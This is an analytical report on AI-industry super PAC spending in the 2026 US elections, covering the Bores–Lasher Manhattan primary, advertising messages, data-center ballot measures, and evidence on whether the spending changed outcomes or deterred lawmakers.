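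Lasher won 41,940 votes and Bores won 37,637. Nina Schwalbe, a scientist who became better known late in the race, finished fourth with 7.2 percent. Conway came fifth, although by early June his campaign had raised more than any other candidate's.

Bores told supporters that the campaign had "made a mark that won't soon be forgotten," according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). He said he had not run to make a point about AI, but that a "handful of oligarchs" opposed to any regulation had decided to make an example of the race. Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Rogelberg reports that Lasher then pledged to pursue Bores's agenda on AI regulation.

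Leading the Future didn't celebrate, and its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favor a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." In October, Public First was still criticizing its rival over lost donors.

Lasher won the general election in November and will take office in January.

### Did the attacks beat Bores?

The attacks could have decided the race, since Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. Think Big spent about $76 for every vote cast in the primary. NOTUS described the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

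Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but the result does not show that the network caused his defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode took the network's muted response as a sign that it knew it was not responsible. Another possible explanation is that the network had little to celebrate, because the winner had co-sponsored the law it had attacked Bores for writing.

The attacks may also have hurt Bores indirectly by attracting wealthy defenders. By the first debate in June, Think Big was running an advertisement that called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests, according to Fortune (2026). Some opponents said he would owe favors to Anthropic or the cryptocurrency industry. Those charges would have been much harder to make if AI and cryptocurrency donors had not helped Bores. No published poll shows how many voters the charges persuaded.

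### Did the attacks make him famous?

During that same debate, three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores. Fortune reported that the spending seemed to have helped him by letting him present himself as the candidate who would regulate AI, and Michigan Public reached a similar conclusion. Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist who supported Lasher, said he had sometimes wondered whether the group attacking Bores was secretly working with him.

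Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. The published polls can't confirm this because they begin in February, more than two months after the network chose him as its target. Only one of them, an early February survey by Schoen Cooperman, had him below 10 percent.

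Bores and Lasher both gained support during the spring, although neither network was attacking Lasher. Between GQR's two polls, Bores rose from 11 to 26 percent and Lasher from 11 to 23. Part of both increases may reflect a change in how GQR treated undecided voters. In Hart's two polls, Bores gained two points and Lasher gained six. The polls suggest that many voters were moving toward the two local legislators as Schlossberg lost support, which would have helped Bores even without the attacks.

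The attacks probably made Bores better known nationally, and they attracted money to his side. But groups supporting him were also advertising from February onward and eventually spent more than twice as much as Think Big, so voters may have learned who he was from his supporters.

### Did local politics decide it?

The race put Nadler and Carolyn Maloney on opposing sides again. In 2022, new district boundaries forced Nadler, from Manhattan's West Side, to run against Maloney, from the East Side, and Nadler won. In 2026, Nadler endorsed Lasher and Maloney endorsed Bores. Nadler endorsed Lasher on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*, before the Public First network had spent anything on the race.

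Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as this history would suggest. He also did well on the Upper East Side, where Bores should have been strong. Bores did best in areas with younger residents, such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

Lasher also had Hochul's endorsement and Bloomberg's $10 million. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) emphasizes his experience and his links to Jewish voters in the country's most heavily Jewish district. Israel was a major campaign issue, but the leading candidates largely agreed on it, so it may have decided fewer votes than its prominence suggests.

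Bores also had strong local support, including endorsements from the city's teachers' union, its largest union of municipal workers and the state labor federation. Establishment support did not guarantee victory that night. In the neighboring 13th District, Representative Adriano Espaillat lost his primary to a challenger endorsed by Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Lasher did not face a Mamdani-backed opponent in the 12th because the mayor stayed out of that race.

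Local loyalties explain the West Side vote better than AI advertising does. The East Side result is harder to explain. Lasher may have done well there because the attacks hurt Bores among people who already knew him, because Bloomberg's money helped, or because voters preferred the more experienced candidate.

The polls can't separate these effects because most of the money arrived after the last published poll, Emerson's in mid-May. Nearly a third of voters were still undecided then. Between that poll and the primary, Lasher gained 17 points and Bores 15. The two sides' advertising may have canceled out, or neither side's may have mattered much. Polls before and after the June advertising that asked people which ads they had seen would have helped. Even with those polls, the effect of AI money would be hard to separate from that of Bloomberg's campaign, which ran during the same weeks.

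### Did the safeguards side lose anything?

The side favoring AI safeguards lost little on policy. Lasher's victory sent one co-sponsor of the RAISE Act to Congress instead of another, and Axios saw no sign that future candidates would abandon support for AI safety. For Leading the Future, $8 million in spending kept out one author of AI legislation but did not stop the district from electing a supporter of regulation.

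Still, co-sponsoring a bill takes less work and knowledge than writing one. Bores had made AI a central part of his campaign and planned to bring a version of the RAISE Act to Congress. Lasher has many other priorities, and he may be less willing to spend time on AI or to oppose his party's leaders over it. His first votes and bills in 2027 will be better evidence than his record as a co-sponsor. Molly White told Michigan Public before the primary that one junior member was unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI law. If she is right, neither side could have gained a great deal from winning the seat.

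Bores's loss did deny the Public First network the example it wanted to set. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the network had hoped to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion." A victory would have shown other politicians that they could write strict AI laws, survive an industry attack and count on help. Instead, they saw that a candidate could get a great deal of help and still lose. If Public First had only wanted a RAISE Act supporter in the seat, it would have had little reason to spend $13 million helping Bores against Lasher.

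## What did the advertisements say, and what did voters think?

Both networks' advertisements were usually about subjects such as President Trump, immigration or health care. Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*, found that both networks largely avoided mentioning AI and that the Manhattan race was the one big exception. Both talked about AI in their advertisements about Alex Bores, who ran in that race.

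### The same donors, opposite messages

Before the March primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for an open House seat. The group promoted him as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior," referring to Trump's Make America Great Again movement, according to The Texas Tribune. It did not mention AI directly, but cited his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China."

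Think Big, the same network's Democratic arm, told voters in Utah that they could trust Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA." Koltai (2026) compared the two advertisements in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, after analyzing more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. Leading the Future ultimately funded both.

The Public First network also tailored its advertisements to each party's voters. In Texas, its Republican arm advertised for Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm for Colin Allred, and each took the view of Trump that its audience was likely to share. In Utah, the network spent more than $950,000 to support Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and one advertisement quoted Trump saying she "will never let you down."

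Koltai found that none of the Gober, McAdams, De La Cruz and Allred advertisements mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune reported that most advertisements from AI-funded super PACs don't mention AI explicitly. A few contained hints. American Mission said Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, would "promote and advance American innovation," which a viewer who knew about the group's donors might have understood as a reference to AI.

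In Manhattan, Think Big first attacked Bores over his former employer's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), NBC News reported. It later brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022, and asked whether this was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids." The network wanted lighter rules, but it presented itself to Manhattan Democrats as worried about safety.

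Jobs and Democracy PAC praised Bores for writing the RAISE Act to "hold big tech accountable." It also accused "right-wing billionaires" of trying to buy the seat, although most of its money came from a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

The nonprofits on both sides were more willing to discuss AI. Public First Action asked New Jersey viewers to tell Representative Josh Gottheimer to support AI safeguards. In a script quoted by WIRED (2026), the influencer campaign for Build American AI warned that if China won the AI race, it could get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs. The networks seem to have avoided AI mainly when asking for votes.

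### Why would an AI group avoid AI?

Brad Carson of Public First told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind," according to Intelligibberish (2026). Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said the debate over AI was still at an early stage and would develop over future elections, according to a summary by Political Bytes (2026).

Carson's answer makes sense for a donor who mainly wants friendly legislators. A member of Congress who won on his loyalty to Trump can vote on an AI bill just as well as one who won on his views about AI. American Mission was also copying other Republican advertisers when it praised Gober as a Trump conservative. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) found that by mid-June, more than half of broadcast advertisements in House and Senate races had mentioned Trump. For Republican candidates,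 the share was above 70 percent.

Leading the Future had another reason to advertise on subjects other than AI. The Texas Tribune cited polls in which most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers in their communities. An advertisement promising that Gober would protect AI companies from state laws could easily have cost him votes.

That reason doesn't explain Public First's choices, because skeptical voters should like a candidate who favors safeguards. In February, Public First Action said it wanted AI policy to become a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Its super PACs' ads for Maloy and De La Cruz did little to advance that goal. The super PACs probably cared more about winning the seats, as Leading the Future did.

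### Can voters judge a message with a hidden purpose?

The Gober advertisement presented him to Texans as a Trump ally and gave them no reason to ask why technology investors wanted him in Congress. The name "American Mission" didn't point to those investors either, since it could belong to almost any group.

In the Utah race, Maloy's opponent, Phil Lyman, couldn't tell why the group was spending $950,000 to defeat him, so an ordinary voter had little chance of knowing. Lyman suspected that the group was supporting Maloy because one of its founders, Chris Stewart, had been her predecessor in Congress. The group told Wieder that it chose her because she had "worked the issue" of AI regulation.

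The networks can reply that the law requires a sponsor to give its name but not its reasons for advertising. Unions and business groups have long advertised on whatever subject they think will win. Such ads may still give voters true and relevant information about a candidate.

Voters could also find out what many of these candidates thought about AI. On their websites, Steinmann called for fewer regulations to keep the country ahead of China, and De La Cruz supported tighter controls on chip exports and better security at AI laboratories. According to Common Dreams, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress started AI Money Watch to show which candidates the largest AI super PAC supports and opposes. The Tech Oversight Project put the groups' advertisements in an online library. But voters had to suspect an AI connection before they would look, and critics of the industry made both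 tools.

The advertisements' hidden purpose matters most when winners claim public support for their AI policies. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the Tribune that the AI groups were electing "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them. If Gober voted to override state AI laws, that therefore wouldn't show that the network had changed his mind. But he couldn't fairly cite an advertisement about being a MAGA warrior as evidence that voters had endorsed the idea. The same applies to Republicans who won with Public First's help and later vote for safeguards.

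### Other advertisers talked about data centers

The AI super PACs avoided the subject of data centers, but candidates and other outside groups spent heavily on advertisements about it. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) counted more than $45 million in such spending from January to August, using records from the tracking firm AdImpact. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that the total had reached $173 million by October 31. That is more than twice what AI super PACs spent on all their federal races.

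By late September, more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centers, according to an Absecon Group analysis cited in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

Each party's share of the messaging depends on whether one counts dollars or campaigns. NPR found about $22 million in advertising for Republicans and $21 million for Democrats, and both parties mostly argued that data centers raise electricity bills and get too many tax breaks. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones that used "tech accountability" messages.

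| | NPR | Tech Oversight Project |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–August | July 1–October 30 |
| Subject | Data centers | Data centers, Big Tech, surveillance, children's online safety |
| Republican side | $22 million, 67 advertisements | 28 campaigns |
| Democratic side | $21 million, 127 advertisements | 125 campaigns |

Democrats may have taken up the subject more in the last two months, but the Tech Oversight Project's search also made a Democratic lead more likely. The project gave priority in the digital archives to candidates and to groups such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, which mainly support Democrats. It wants Democrats to campaign against large technology companies, so it has an interest in showing that many do.

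It also argues that campaigns test a message carefully before they pay to broadcast it, so such wide use must mean the message works. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because campaigns also copy each other, and some test a message and lose anyway.

The committee that works to elect Republican senators called data centers a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" in an internal memo that NPR obtained. The committee was worried about Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers." It warned technology companies in the memo that if Husted lost, politicians across the country would become wary of data centers. Husted had championed data centers as lieutenant governor, but in the Senate he introduced a bill to protect customers from the higher electricity prices that data centers can cause. He denied that he had changed his position.

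### How AI money became an attack line

Some candidates attacked AI industry donors as well as data centers. One advertisement cited by the Tech Oversight Project criticized Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina, for having an AI super PAC's support. In Texas, Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico criticized technology companies' donations to his opponent, Ken Paxton.

Republicans used the issue too. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him. He then criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his successful campaign for the state Senate, Axios reported.

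Annie Andrews, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and used the name for a campaign website. *Data Center Darline* (2026) quotes Graham as saying "I just said I'm for data centers," and accuses her of backing almost $70 billion in tax breaks for them. The campaign also said that a pro-AI super PAC had spent more than $1.1 million on Graham, and it named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors.

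Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future eventually spent $4.8 million to support Graham, according to Stan. The spending gave Andrews more evidence for her argument. Portuondo (2026), in *Energy politics prominent in big South Carolina Senate primary*, reported in August that lesser-known Republicans were already making a similar attack, using AI infrastructure against their rivals for the nomination. Andrews won in November, but she and Graham also differed in many other ways.

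A candidate who promises to refuse AI money can return a check from an executive or from AnthroPAC, but can only publicly ask a super PAC to stay out of the race and criticize its advertisements if they run anyway.

The April appeal to Democrats to reject Leading the Future's support was therefore partly a request for public criticism. It did not cover Public First's super PACs, which took more than $3 million from Anthropic employees. A voter who dislikes all election spending by the AI industry would want candidates to promise to reject both groups' support. Micah Lasher came closer to that position when he told both of the large AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

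By October, even Sam Altman of OpenAI thought that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

### Forty of 41 local votes

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided against data centers in 40 of them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

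Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities approved complete bans. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory, so officials may ignore the results.

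Voters' complaints about data centers were mostly local, including electricity bills, water use, noise and land use. Voters also wanted local control, according to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. In Texas, the dispute was also about public money. Talarico wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which could cost a projected $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers."

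The result of 40 out of 41 doesn't measure national opinion, because these measures reached the ballot in places where data centers were already controversial, and half of them were in one state. A Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites gives a better idea of opinion outside those towns. In October, it found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Unlike most of the surveys in the Bores race, it wasn't paid for by the networks or campaigns. But it took place during a Senate campaign full of attacks on data centers, and people who support a pause may still accept new ones later under stricter conditions.

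### Opposing data centers is different from regulating models

These results do not necessarily show support for the program of Carson's network. Local and state governments can settle most of the dispute behind the ban in Defiance through zoning, taxes and electricity prices, but such a ban does not make a developer test whether its models could help with biological weapons. A federal testing law would govern what a handful of companies must do before they release a model, wherever they keep their computers, and would not lower anyone's electricity bill in Ohio.

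People can easily support regulation of AI developers without opposing data centers, or the reverse. Anthropic wants strict duties for developers of advanced models and needs enormous data centers to train its own. A homeowner who objects to a noisy data center nearby may have no opinion about safety reports, or may be happy for the company to build in the next county.

AI safeguards and data centers were also separate issues in Utah's June primaries. Maloy and Lyman both criticized the handling of a huge data center project near the Great Salt Lake, so the project can't explain why an AI safeguards group preferred Maloy. Lyman described himself as "pro-transparency" and not against data centers. In another district, Karianne Lisonbee made the same project central to her campaign against Representative Blake Moore. Moore emphasized national security and a local voice in managing water, did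 not directly oppose the project, and won.

Both kinds of opposition may still come from a general distrust of technology companies, which could also make voters more open to rules on models. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that people despise both "the data center buildout" and the AI systems that may take their jobs. Lasher supported both the RAISE Act and a moratorium on data centers. Koltai notes that distrust of AI crosses party lines.

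But the ballot measures can't show how many voters make that connection, because none of them was about models. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both subjects, and whether they would still want model testing if it delayed useful products or let Chinese companies catch up.

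## Did the spending change who won?

Most of the candidates that AI groups supported won their primaries, but most of those who then faced a close general election lost. Whether the spending changed these results depends on how the same candidates would have done without it. Win-loss records don't measure that, whether Leading the Future cites its primaries as proof that its money worked or critics cite November as proof that it failed.

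### The record in the primaries

Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by the end of June. CNBC reported that 25 of them had won their primaries, two had not yet had their primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Alex Bores, the only candidate Leading the Future opposed, also lost. Public First's super PACs had entered 11 races, and every candidate they supported except Bores had won.

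Public First won 10 of its 11 races, but about half of what its super PACs spent over the cycle went to Bores, who lost. Apart from him, it spent mostly on Republicans. Before the election, Citation Needed counted $6.5 million in support for Republicans and only about $2.4 million for Democrats other than Bores.

The AI and crypto industries' super PACs, taken together, also had a higher success rate by seats than by dollars. White's *Election results* examined 88 seats where these groups had spent money before the general election. They got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but 28 percent of the $133.8 million went to the losing side because the groups spent far more on the races they lost than on a typical win.

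After the Illinois primaries in March, Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that the two industries had mostly lost, while Fox News reported that Leading the Future was claiming victory. Most of the losing money came from crypto, which spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in a House race, but both candidates won. Leading the Future won one of its two most expensive Illinois races and lost the other.

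### Why a high win rate proves little

If each of Leading the Future's 28 candidates already had a 90 percent chance of winning, about 25 of them would win on average without the network's spending (28 × 0.9 = 25.2). If the races were also independent, the chance of 25 or more wins would be about 69 percent.

Two of the 28 primaries were still to come, so the network's actual record was 25 wins out of 26. If each candidate had a 90 percent chance of winning, as in the example, an average of 23.4 of the 26 would win, and 25 or more would win about a quarter of the time. The network did slightly better than that average, but chance could easily explain the difference.

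The advertising could also have had a real effect that these numbers don't show. If it had raised every candidate's chance of winning from 90 to 95 percent, it would have added only one or two wins among 28 candidates, too few to detect in a single season of primaries.

The true odds in these primaries are unknown, but a 90 percent chance of winning is a reasonable guess for many of the network's candidates, who included sitting members such as Ritchie Torres and newcomers whom President Trump had endorsed. Crypto groups choose candidates in a similar way. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that 27 of 39 candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, had at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

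A group's win rate is more useful when races are sorted by how close they were. After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, said its side had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates.

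Candidates the AI super PACs spent nothing on provide a rough comparison. Citation Needed's list of direct contributions includes 20 such candidates, 15 of whom were on the November ballot. In late October, the Cook Political Report, which rates the closeness of races, considered 11 of them likely or nearly certain to win, and all 11 won. Of the other four, three lost and one was in a race that had no result yet. The group is small and donors did not choose it at random, but it shows that favorites can all win without help from an AI super PAC.

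AnthroPAC's win rate would be even less useful for judging whether spending changed who won, because almost all its recipients already held office and many were not up for election. One of its Republican recipients, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, lost his seat despite its support.

### What research says about campaign money

Political scientists and economists have tried to separate the effect of money from the strength of the candidates who attract it. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt, 1994) compared US House elections between 1972 and 1990 in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. This design removes the effect of lasting differences between candidates and between districts. Spending an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars, roughly $250,000 today, raised a candidate's share of the vote by at most about a third of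 a percentage point.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, campaigns contacted some voters and not others, mostly through visits, calls and mail. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Contact did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where they cannot rely on party labels.

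Television ads can have larger effects, but they fade. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the Texas governor's 2006 campaign, which randomized when and how heavily its ads ran in different cities. The heaviest advertising raised the governor's support by about five percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

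*The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. Seeing one advertisement changed vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and the effect did not differ much between the primary season and the general election. But nearly everyone already had an opinion about those candidates. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared neighboring counties that received different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018, and found much larger effects in elections for lower offices than in presidential elections.

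AI money should matter most when little-known candidates compete in a primary, the advertisements run close to the vote, and opponents cannot afford to respond. Several open safe seats in Texas fit that description, so Leading the Future may well have helped some of its candidates there. The Manhattan primary fits less well because both sides advertised heavily. A Senate race in November is one of the places where $5 million is least likely to change the result, because party labels are on the ballot and voters see plenty of other advertising.

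None of these studies measured the effects of AI super PACs. A super PAC network could have measured its own effect by choosing at random which cities saw its advertisements first and then polling people in all of those cities. Without such an experiment, even the network cannot know how many votes it gained.

### AI groups in close November races

Leading the Future and Public First largely avoided close general election races. Sledge reports that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to such races by late October. Stan, citing WIRED, reports that Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, still mostly in safe seats.

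The table lists the nine competitive races with AI money that had a declared winner by the following morning. Most of the figures come from White. They include spending in the primaries, because a group that helps choose a nominee has a stake in whether that person wins. White counts Alliance for a Better Future, a separate conservative group, as an AI group. Its Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned against letting politicians such as Bernie Sanders regulate it.

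| Race | AI group | Spending | Candidate helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network | $4.8 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future network | $509,000, in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000, against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) | Won |
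| Alabama 2nd District | Public First network | $960,000, in the primary | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First network | $263,000, in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First network | $600,000, against Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
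| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |

Seven of the eight Republicans lost, and both Democrats won. The only Republican winner, Ricketts, faced an independent instead of a Democrat. Someone who predicted that Republicans would lose all nine races, without knowing anything about AI money, would have been right in eight.

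On November 4, Fortune tallied the closest races and reached a similar result. According to Stan's summary, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. Marques lost even though officials had redrawn his Alabama district to favor Republicans and he had the backing of Public First, which prefers stronger AI rules.

Buckhout's defeat also shows why a primary win can matter less than it seems to. In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had helped three Republicans win nominations in Texas and North Carolina. It described their seats as red and said the results had "all but" guaranteed three new allies in Congress. The North Carolina winner was almost certainly Buckhout, who then lost to the Democratic incumbent.

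American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint. His Montana district was relatively safe, but the race was still too close to call the morning after the election.

### South Carolina and the Democratic wave

Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Stan puts the spending by two of its super PACs at $4.8 million. White counted nearly $4.1 million the morning after the vote. Citation Needed later showed $5.2 million, and its figure is probably higher because reports of late spending were still arriving. White's figure covers both the Republican primary runoff, which Graham won, and the general election, which Graham lost.

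Annie Andrews, who beat Graham, had made the AI industry's support for Graham a campaign issue. In her victory speech, she said local people should make decisions about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies" (Hendrix 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*). The super PAC money may therefore have lost Graham some votes. But Republicans also lost Senate races in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups spent very little, and in Texas, where White lists crypto spending but none by AI groups, so Graham might easily have lost without the network's help.

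The Democratic wave was much broader than AI policy. Democrats took both chambers of Congress and gained governorships and seats in state legislatures. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) found that wealthy donors of many kinds had lost. Billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, and Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas. Rich opponents of California's proposed wealth tax were doing better, since the measure was trailing the day after the election. Kalla and Broockman would expect a campaign to have more effect on that vote because the measure had no party label.

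Crypto spending in Ohio is the clearest sign that a party's fortunes can outweigh money. Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024 after Fairshake spent $40 million against him. He won in 2026, when the national mood had changed, even though the industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate. Brown also faced a different opponent, so the two races are not fully comparable, but his win is a good reason to doubt that Fairshake's money alone beat him in 2024.

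Others give more of the credit to voters' anger about AI. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an *In These Times* opinion article by two organizers who campaigned on the issue, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56 percent of voters called data centers a key issue in their choice for Congress. The poll does not show how many voters switched parties because of data centers.

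The organizers also found that about half of the incumbents who took money from the data company Palantir lost, including six of the eight who received the most from its executives. This figure has the opposite flaw to a super PAC's high win rate, because donors who try to help allies at risk of losing will support many losers, whether or not their money does any harm. If most of these incumbents were Republicans in close districts, the wave would explain much of the pattern.

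But the wave cannot explain why Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom the organizers call "pro-tech," lost to a progressive in what Punchbowl News described as an AI proxy battle. Races like his, in which the Republican brand played no part, are better evidence that support from the technology industry had begun to hurt candidates.

### Which verdict fits the results?

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Democratic control of Congress will probably help the group's cause by making it harder to pass a weak federal law that overrides state ones. But Public First did little to bring about that control, since it spent little on the general election and, outside the Bores race, mostly supported Republicans. It had planned to enter 50 to 60 races, but Citation Needed had counted only 14 shortly before the election.

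Leading the Future defined success differently. In the spring, its co-leader Zac Moffatt told Fox News that its primary wins had allowed it to expand, and in July its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios that it was building a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions." A group that wants allies in both parties can lose one expensive Senate race and still have dozens of them in the next Congress. But the network cannot credit its advertising for allies who already agreed with it and would have won anyway.

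WIRED judged that the network "didn't really impact the midterms," in the words of the article's web address. That is the best supported of these verdicts for the general election, because Leading the Future mostly backed favorites and lost the one close race on which it spent heavily. It is less well supported for the primaries, where the research suggests that money can matter and nobody has measured the effect of this spending.

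In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His remark is useful mainly as a sign that the industry's leaders were losing confidence in this kind of spending. He made it before the votes, so it cannot be a judgment on the results, and he had a reason to distance OpenAI from a network that had embarrassed it.

### Did the threat change what lawmakers did?

A super PAC could lose most of its close races and still get the laws it wants if legislators fear becoming its next target. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that can threaten to fund a politician's opponent. If the politician gives in, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so public records show only a small part of its influence. The model predicts that groups with narrow interests will support one side of a race and give mainly to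 likely winners, a pattern the paper finds in House elections from 1984 to 1990.

Leading the Future's spending looks similar, but a group might also support likely winners to gain access to them or to improve its win rate.

Crypto is the best precedent. The Argument says Fairshake's victories in 2024 probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose rules the industry opposed. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar, and advanced a broader crypto bill. But the same election gave the industry a friendly president and Republican majorities in both chambers, so these results do not show that fear of Fairshake changed any lawmaker's vote. White argues that Sherrod Brown's return has since given lawmakers much less reason to be afraid.

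For AI, no direct evidence has emerged that a member of Congress changed a bill, a vote or a public position because of Leading the Future. The closest case is in New York, where the network chose Bores as its target in November 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul, who faced reelection the next year, signed the weakened RAISE Act in December. The timing fits deterrence, but technology companies had also lobbied for changes, President Trump had just ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws, and California had already passed a milder law that Hochul could copy. Any of these could explain her decision without the super PAC.

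Other politicians, including Doug Fiefia in Utah and Micah Lasher in New York, kept supporting AI rules despite the pressure. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores told The Intercept the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Bores had written AI legislation and lost his race, so he had reason to look for some good in the result.

Many candidates were also willing to attack the industry. The Tech Oversight Project found only two advertisements by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. In 2026, it found messages about holding technology companies accountable in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. But the spending could still deter candidates from a fight over model testing, which few voters follow, even if they campaign against data centers, which are unpopular.

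The network may even have deterred the wrong people. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, wrote after the Manhattan primary that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. He thought Lasher, who wants a moratorium on data centers, could do more damage to the industry's priorities, according to an article republished by Encode. By then, OpenAI, the company most closely associated with the network, had also begun to support stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, while the network was still punishing Bores for wanting strict rules.

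Public First's influence on lawmakers is just as hard to establish. In July, Brad Carson told CNBC that he had seen more AI bills and more discussion of them, especially as powerful models such as Mythos and Claude Fable drew attention to the risks. That attention could explain the increase without any election spending.

A better test would compare lawmakers' willingness to sponsor strict AI bills before and after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. If its threat works, that willingness should have fallen more among members who face a serious primary than among those with no challenger. The next Congress will be a good time to check, because supporters of the FRONTIER Act must reintroduce it and members will have to decide whether to cosponsor it. Researchers would also need to interview legislative staff, since there is no public record of bills that lawmakers were too afraid to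 write.

### Plans for 2028

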